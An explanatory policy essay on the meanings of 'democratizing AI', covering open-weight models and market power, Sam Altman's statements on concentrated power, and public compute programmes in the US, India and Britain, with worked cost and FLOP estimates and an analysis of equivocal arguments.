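Openness can strengthen the companies that own the infrastructure. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make this argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a 2024 article in Nature. They accept that open models can be easier to examine, reuse and adapt, but argue that this doesn't by itself create meaningful competition, because a few large companies still control most of the compute, data and routes to customers. These companies also benefit from free outside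 work. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, both widely used sets of tools for building AI. When outside developers build with these tools, the companies can more easily adopt their work.

This helps explain why so many sellers of chips and cloud services signed the letter. A free model is worth more to its users if they can get compute, so a company that saves $50,000 by using one instead of a closed model may spend part of the savings on renting more chips. Nvidia can profit from that spending whichever model companies choose. News Anyway names Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, as one of Moonshot's backers.

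Users can still gain from open weights, even if the critique is right. Someone who rents computers to run an open-weight model can move it to another cloud provider if the first one raises its price. With a closed model, they can use only the providers its developer has chosen. Open weights therefore take some power from the model's developer, and cloud providers gain less of it if they have to compete for customers. But customers can switch only if another provider has computers available. If every large provider is full, or if they all raise their prices together, customers have little bargaining power.

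Small open-weight models run on ordinary laptops, so a translator whose work needs only a small model can run one without relying on an AI company or a cloud provider. For tasks that need the most capable models, she still depends on whoever owns the hardware, even if the weights are open.

### Many attackers instead of one ruler

Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that opponents of open weights also fear that people will use models without safeguards to carry out attacks. The argument that wider access reduces the power of those who control AI assumes that people with similar tools will hold one another in check. That is reasonable if defending is about as easy as attacking. If attacking is much easier, a small group could harm millions of people even if they all have the same model.

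Suppose a model lets a competent biologist design a dangerous virus in a month, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes two years. Giving everyone the model would prevent any one person from monopolising it, but it would also let thousands of people start an epidemic. Frightened voters might then accept far-reaching government control over AI, so wide access could end up concentrating power.

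This objection is weaker for cyberattacks, at least against targets that can install fixes quickly. The Hugging Face case is some evidence for the signatories' claim that open models help defenders. Since nobody can recall published weights, it makes sense to test for each of these dangers before release, as Amodei proposes. The signatories also favour protections based on "demonstrated harms", but protections adopted after an engineered epidemic would come too late.

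### Altman's warnings about concentrated power

Altman has repeatedly presented wide access as protection against concentrated power. In July 2026, on the podcast *Relentless*, he described the current fight as one between "AI authoritarianism" and liberty. News Anyway quotes him saying of AI, "We are going to put this in the hands of people." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters the same month that AI and its use are "very important to democratize", and that more models and more usage are good.

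Altman has since addressed competition, which The Decoder had criticised him for neglecting in his April principles. In an interview covered by NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*, he said he believed in pluralism and added, "I don't think only us having it is good either." He thought several companies with competing systems would be better for society than one dominant company. This argument is stronger than the one from access alone, because customers could switch to a competitor. But three or four companies could still make similar decisions about prices, safety and acceptable use, and their customers would have little influence over any of them.

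Critics point out that Altman runs one of the main AI suppliers. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, notes that OpenAI's most powerful models are closed, though it released two smaller open-weight ones in 2025. People who use ChatGPT have AI "in their hands" in the sense that they can act with it, but OpenAI still decides which models they get, at what price and under which rules. Altman's warnings may still be sincere and correct, but because OpenAI keeps this control, selling more of its products is poor protection against the danger he describes.

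Altman's own account of that danger supports this criticism. In October, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, he told staff that the race for the most advanced AI could end in three ways:

- An international body, modelled on the one that monitors nuclear energy, audits the most powerful systems before release and controls the world's consumption of compute.
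- The leading laboratories merge into one organisation, which removes the pressure to compete.
- One developer builds an AI system that can improve itself, pulls ahead of everyone else and cuts its rivals off from chips.

Altman reportedly favoured the international body and called the last outcome, dominance by one company, "terrible". Giving more people access to ChatGPT would not prevent it, since that company would win by controlling the chips. The other two outcomes would rely on central control. An international body or a merged laboratory could restrain a reckless developer, but either would have enormous power, so it would matter who appointed its leaders and who could remove them.

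Infobae reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body for frontier AI, and that Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Shared safety standards can slow a dangerous race to develop AI, but the companies that write them can also use them to keep competitors out.

OpenAI has since called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, in an essay described by The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Developers would need stronger safeguards before passing each threshold. During the summer, Altman had said that trading liberty for safety always turns out to be a long-term loss. The two positions are compatible if the limits apply to what laboratories build and leave people free to use existing models. But OpenAI would then be asking for rules that bind suppliers,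 which concern governance rather than access.

### When access shifts power

Wider access to AI shifts power away from a supplier when its users can leave and it can't stop them. How much power shifts depends on who else could still stop them from leaving.

| Kind of access | Who could still cut users off | When it reduces a supplier's power |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from one company | The company, or a government that can give it orders | Hardly ever, unless users have enforceable rights against the company |
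| Hosted access from several competing companies | All of them, if they act alike or obey the same government | When switching is cheap and the models are similarly good |
| Open weights on rented computers | Cloud providers, and the developer if its licence restricts hosting | When compute is plentiful and users can move between providers |
| Open weights on one's own computers | Nobody, for a model that users already have | When the model is good enough for the task and users can afford to run it |

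Even a good alternative protects people only as customers. Suppose a company is developing a dangerous system in secret while selling an excellent chatbot. Its customers could all switch to Kimi K3, but they have no reason to if they don't know about the system. If they do know, some may stay because most of the risk falls on other people. Those people may never have used the chatbot, so they can't put pressure on the company by switching. To restrain it, they would need laws, courts or a binding vote.

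## How does the case for a public compute cluster change with the meaning?

The case for a public compute cluster is strongest when the aim is to let more people develop AI. A thousand chips can support many research projects whose leaders couldn't otherwise afford them, but would give a million people only a few dollars' worth of AI each. The cluster would spread profits or decision-making only if its rules gave the public a share of either.

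### Three public compute programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers computing, data and models from government agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, says the NAIRR pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024 and has more than 25 private partners. Bruch (2026) reports that NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run a permanent operations centre. Even if the centre spent all of that on renting chips at $2 an hour each, it could rent only about 400 for the five years, so the programme's capacity depends mainly on its partners.

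GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* describes the NAIRR pilot's intended users as researchers at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions. They apply for an allocation instead of renting chips by the hour. NAIRR therefore serves the democratization of development. When the US government began planning the programme, it said its goal was "democratizing" access to AI research, as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* (2021), a critical submission to the planners.

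India's programme is larger and also helps companies. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about ₹104 billion ($1.1 billion) and subsidises time on chips that private companies install. By June 2026 it had brought in more than 45,000 chips, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) lists start-ups with AI experience, small businesses, public bodies, and researchers with an h-index of at least 5 (at least five papers with five or more citations each) as eligible to apply. Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip used for an hour) get automatic monthly approval, while a committee reviews larger ones.

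IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) lists a server with eight H100 chips at ₹1,224 an hour in March 2026, or ₹153 per chip. The maximum subsidy of 40% would reduce the price per chip to about ₹92 ($0.95) an hour, which matches the highest subsidised rate in Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026).

These rules mainly serve development. The Statesman quotes two people who work on the programme as wanting developing nations to move from "AI takers" to "AI makers". But many applicants want to use the chips to run models for their customers. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) cites a cloud consultant, Abhijeet Kate, who estimates that more than 60% of start-ups requesting access want it for inference, though training still consumes about 80% of the GPU-hours. The programme therefore also widens use, through the products these companies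 sell.

Britain's AI Research Resource has fewer chips but offers some very large awards. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three ways to get time on it: up to 10,000 GPU-hours for researchers in universities, companies and other organisations, up to 20,000 for small and medium-sized firms, and between 50,000 and 1.4 million for larger projects in priority areas of science. Small firms can also use Zenith, a newer machine in Cambridge, and should wait no more than two weeks for access, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

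Academics pay nothing for this computing time, but companies must cover part of a project's cost. *AI open access call* (2026), which sets the rules for the larger projects, caps compute at 70% of the cost of a small firm's industrial research and 45% of the cost of its experimental development, which is closer to the market. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* requires all projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. These rules serve AI development and the use of AI in fields such as fusion energy and medicine.

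### What 1,000 chips could do in a month

Suppose a government makes 1,000 H100 chips available for 30 days. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, which gives:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster would need about 40 years to supply that much compute.

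The example cluster could still train a useful smaller model. Financial Express reports that EKA-1, a model developed with IndiaAI's support, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the cluster could perform in 34 days.

Fine-tuning takes much less. Consider a model that uses 10¹¹ (100 billion) parameters for each token, known as its active parameters. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes:

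6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The cluster could do this about 1,700 times in the month.

If the government instead used the chips to answer people's questions, each token would take 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and the cluster could process at most about 5 trillion tokens. A million people could each use about 5 million tokens, enough for around 170 chatbot answers of 1,000 tokens every day for the month, or for five AI agent jobs of a million tokens each.

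The month comes to 720,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost $1.44 million, or $1.44 per person for a million people. The cost per person stays below $2 only if a GPU-hour costs less than $2.78. India's unsubsidised H100 price, about $1.58, is well below this limit. In Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, India's IT minister gives a global rate of $2.50 to $3. At the $5.97 that Westenberg reported for Amazon in October 2026, the cost would be $4.30 per person. A government that negotiates well could therefore pay $2 an hour, but at least one large provider currently charges much more.

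The calculation also assumes a rate of 40%, which is reasonable for a well-run training job but optimistic for inference, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. As a rough check, Moonshot charges $75 for 5 million output tokens from Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, close to the model in the example. Moonshot's profit and other costs account for part of the difference, but it suggests that the cluster would produce far fewer than 5 trillion tokens.

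Memory is another limit. Kimi K3 needs 20 H100s just to hold its weights, so the cluster could run at most 50 copies at once, and it could fine-tune fewer because fine-tuning needs more memory than inference. The estimates also leave out failed runs, gaps between jobs, staff and data storage. If researchers need ten attempts for every good result, 1,700 runs produce 170 good results.

### One cluster, four aims

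The same 1,000 chips need different rules depending on what the government wants to spread.

| Aim | Who should be eligible | What counts as success | Main risk | Safeguard | Evidence that would defeat the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | People who can't afford AI that meets their needs | They complete useful tasks they couldn't do before | Misuse, and a state that can read people's requests | Hosted access with checks for misuse and strict privacy rules | Free or cheap services already meet the same needs |
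| Development | Researchers, small firms and neglected communities with workable projects | Models, findings or fixes that would not otherwise exist | A user creates a dangerous model and releases it | Review of the model and purpose as well as the amount of compute | Applicants could rent chips anyway, or mainly lack data or skills |
| Profits | Firms as users, residents as owners | Residents receive more than they paid | Taxpayers bear losses while firms keep gains | Shares or fees agreed before the firm gets any chips | The same money would earn residents more elsewhere |
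| Governance | People affected by the cluster's work, and independent testers | Public decisions change who gets chips or how AI is regulated | Officials or well-organised applicants take control | Binding powers, published reasons and a right of appeal | Public participation never changes a decision |

### A small allowance for a million people

Dividing the cluster equally among a million people would do little for most of them, because many already use free chatbots and an allowance worth a few dollars would not buy much more help. The chips could make more difference if the government concentrated them on people with a particular need. If 10,000 clients of a legal aid service shared the cluster for the same month, each could have about 500 million tokens, enough for agents to go through long files and prepare several drafts. A lawyer would still need to check the results.

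The government could test whether more inference would help clients resolve their disputes before buying chips. It could give one group of clients paid access to a commercial service, leave another group with their usual help, and compare how many in each resolve their disputes. If the first group did no better, more inference would not solve the problem. If it did better, the government would still have to compare the cluster's cost with the price of more commercial subscriptions.

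A public provider, like a private one, could monitor what people ask. Monitoring by the state is a particular concern because a tenant might use the service to challenge a government agency, or an immigrant might ask about their legal status. The cluster's operator should keep only the records it needs to check for misuse and should not share them with other agencies without a court order.

### Tiered access for developers

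In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) advised NAIRR's planners not to focus only on training. They expected much academic research to use large, already trained models that stay on their developers' computers. They therefore recommended that NAIRR offer researchers an API for such models and let them spend their compute budgets on it, even when another organisation hosts the model.

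Their examples show that studying a model can cost far less than training one. They estimated that Google's PaLM, then a leading language model, cost between $9 million and $23 million to train. A study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 probably needed about 10,000 short prompts and cost around $24. Hosted access would also let academics share their own models without publishing the weights, while the operator watched for misuse.

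Heim and Anderljung also wanted larger compute awards to get more review. A team requesting little compute would describe its project and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would spot-check whether the team used the chips as promised. A team requesting a lot might need outside audits, tests by experts who try to make the model misbehave, and a policy for publishing and using the model. They chose compute as the measure because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because the purpose of a general model is hard to predict.

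This is good advice for training new models but leaves a gap for fine-tuning. In the worked example, a billion-token run takes about 417 GPU-hours, so an Indian applicant could do about twelve without exceeding the limit for automatic approval. Even one short run could remove the safeguards from a model that is already good at finding security flaws. Heim and Anderljung accept that compute shouldn't be the only measure, and suggest stricter rules for risky fields such as health care. A programme could also ask applicants which model they plan to modify. A team adapting a small translation model could then start at once, while a team modifying a model with strong cyberattack capabilities would need a closer review and perhaps a secure system that prevents it from downloading the weights.

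People also disagree about whether to spread chips widely or concentrate them. Hari Balaji, a technology consultant at EY India, told Singh that India should give its subsidised chips to "a few deserving players" because scale matters so much for frontier models. This argument fails with 1,000 chips, since even a single recipient would get only 0.2% of the compute behind Grok 4. It is more plausible with the 100,000 chips India hopes to have by the end of 2026. If they were all H100s in one cluster, they could match Grok 4's training compute in about five months. But India's programme buys several kinds of chips from separate companies, so no single developer could use them all in one training run.

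Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, would instead start with basic allocations for researchers in safety and multilingual language technology. Singh reports his concern that first-come, first-served allocation would favour institutions that already know how to write proposals. Automatic approval reduces this problem for small projects, but an h-index requirement adds to it, because a promising student may not have published five papers yet.

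### The problem of unused chips

A public cluster can also fail because too few people use it. Martin Tisné, an advocate of public-interest AI, warned about unused data centres at a session of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. A remedy appears in the title of the official account of that session, NeGD's *AI Resources Must Be Directed Towards Clearly Defined Public-Interest Outcomes* (2026).

India's experience supports the warning. The Takshashila Institution found in February 2026 that the national compute portal had just over 300 users almost a year after it opened, and that only 15,114 of about 40,000 chips were in use. By August, the government had approved 237 subsidised projects totalling 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 45,000 chips together could supply those hours in less than nine days. The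 total probably leaves out some large users, because the 15,114 chips in use in February could have supplied the same hours in under a month.

In October, a senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government was therefore likely to encourage the companies that supply the chips to sell time on them worldwide at commercial rates. It also planned to buy five years of time on the next 10,000 chips and pass it on to applicants. This protects the suppliers, but taxpayers pay for hours nobody uses. If the government paid ₹115 an hour, the average of the earlier bids, and users took up only 38% of the time, as in February, each hour used would cost about ₹300.

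Low use does not prove that researchers have enough compute. Outlook Respawn reports that two suppliers were late installing their chips, so some of the listed capacity may not have been available. Kate told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases created risks for fine-tuning, and that founders wanted predictable access more than cheaper compute. Takshashila Institution blames slow approvals and recommends vouchers that recipients could spend with any cloud provider that meets common technical standards. Recipients would have to publish the models and datasets they produced. The vouchers would mean fewer empty data centres, but publication should not be compulsory for a model that could help someone attack a hospital.

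Whether selling spare computing time abroad is a failure depends on the aim. The sales do little for Indian researchers who still can't get steady access. They could help share profits if the state received part of the income, although Business Standard describes them as a way to keep the suppliers profitable. For governance, some idle capacity can even be useful, because chips reserved for urgent safety tests could be worth paying for even if they went unused for most of the year.

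### A public stake in the results

Subsidising chips can increase private profits without giving the public a share. According to ANI, the IndiaAI Mission is supporting 20 proposals for new foundation models, and the applicants keep the intellectual property. Indians may benefit from the models, and the government can tax any profits, but the subsidy by itself doesn't give Indians a share of those profits.

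India also supports up to 25% of start-ups' compute costs through a mix of grants and equity, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office. This arrangement could give the public more, because the equity, unlike the grants, gives the state a stake in later profits.

Suppose the government gave a start-up a month's use of the whole cluster, worth $1.44 million, in return for 5% of its shares. The government would break even if the company's value reached $28.8 million. If the company later sold for $100 million, the government would receive $5 million. But most start-ups do not succeed. If the government made the same deal with ten companies, and nine failed while the tenth sold for $100 million, it would spend $14.4 million to get back $5 million. It would need larger stakes or a much bigger success for residents to profit.

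Charging fees would be less risky. The government could lend chips to universities for free and charge companies the commercial rate, then use the income to buy more chips or pay residents. This would share only the money the cluster earns, not the profits of the wider AI industry. It would also put off small firms that can't pay until they have customers, so a rule designed to share profits could exclude some of the people that a programme to widen AI development is meant to help.

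### Public decisions about the cluster

Britain's allocation process gives applicants some influence. Under *AI open access call*, each applicant reviews up to five other proposals. The organisers sort all the proposals into three tiers and use a partial lottery to choose among some of the good ones. But officials make the final decision and can pause a project to make room for urgent national work.

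The lottery may be fairer to researchers from less famous institutions, but it does not democratize governance. It only selects who receives the chips, while a citizens' assembly uses a lottery to choose people to deliberate about them. Patients who might benefit from medical research and people whom a new model might harm have no role unless they also apply for compute.

In a more democratic process, a panel of randomly selected residents might decide how much of the month's computing time should go to medicine, local languages and safety tests, and experts would then choose the best proposals in each area. The panel would give residents real authority over public compute if the cluster's managers had to follow its decision, but it would make no difference if the managers always kept their original plan.

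A cluster can also help the public oversee AI made elsewhere. Reserving 1% of the month's capacity for independent testers would provide up to 50 billion tokens, enough for 50,000 agent trials of a million tokens each. Testing closed models would require the owner's cooperation, though Heim and Anderljung suggest that a government could require access to its own high-stakes models. For this to count as democratic governance, elected representatives or another public body would also have to act on the results.

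If democratizing AI means sharing control over it, owning the chips matters less than setting the rules for their use. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a planned supercomputer in India that will have American chips and funding from the United Arab Emirates but will operate under Indian rules on governance and data. India can therefore gain some control over a machine it did not pay for. However, that control belongs to the Indian government, and residents share in it only as far as they can influence their government. A government that controls scarce chips could also deny them to a university that criticises it. This would be harder if an independent body allocated the chips and applicants could appeal its decisions.

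### "The cluster democratizes AI, so the public gains a say"

Supporters of public compute may be tempted by this argument:

1. The cluster democratizes AI.
2. Whatever democratizes AI gives the public a say in decisions about AI.
3. Therefore, the cluster gives the public a say in decisions about AI.

The argument only sounds valid because "democratizes" changes meaning between the premises. The first premise is true if the word means that more people can train and modify models, and the second is true if it means that the public gains influence over decisions. If we use the development meaning in both, the second premise is false, since a researcher can fine-tune a model without having any influence over xAI or a ministry. If we use the governance meaning in both, the first premise needs evidence about who runs the cluster, which the number of chips or users doesn't provide.

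To repair the argument, its supporters could replace the first premise with the specific claim that the cluster's charter lets a panel of residents decide how to divide its chips, and that the managers must obey. They would then have to narrow the conclusion, because residents would have a say over this cluster but not over AI in general. Supporters could also show that researchers use the chips to find faults in AI systems and that regulators have to respond. The public would then have indirect influence, but each step would need evidence.

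The NAIRR Task Force (2023), which officially planned the programme, described it as an opportunity to "design in" governance processes that reinforce America's democratic values. This correctly treats democratic governance as something the designers have to add, so the finished cluster would not by itself be proof of public control.

### "Democratizing compute is dangerous"

Opponents can make a similar mistake:

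1. Giving unvetted people the compute to modify powerful models makes AI more dangerous.
2. Giving them this compute is a way of democratizing compute.
3. Therefore, democratizing compute is dangerous.
4. Sharing a cluster's income and letting residents set its rules are also ways of democratizing compute.
5. Therefore, these are dangerous too.

The first two premises concern only some kinds of development. They support the third statement only if "democratizing compute" means giving unvetted people compute for those kinds of development. In the fourth, the phrase also covers money and decisions. A resident who receives a $5 dividend from the cluster doesn't get access to its chips. A panel that sets the cluster's rules might require more vetting than the cluster's managers would have chosen.

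The opponents could repair the argument by naming the activity they fear, such as letting anonymous users fine-tune open-weight models that are good at cyberattacks. They would also have to show that the cluster adds to the risk, since criminals may already have other ways to get compute. The example's fine-tuning run of 417 GPU-hours would cost about $830 at $2 an hour and $2,500 at Amazon's price. Many criminal groups could pay that, so free chips would add little danger if commercial providers accept the same customers. Free chips would add more danger if those providers turned suspicious customers away and the public cluster did not. In that case, vetting users would reduce the danger without closing the cluster to everyone else.

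Objections to the other meanings need different evidence. For example, testing whether a fine-tuned model helps hackers would not establish whether AI revenue makes governments lenient or whether residents underestimate rare disasters.
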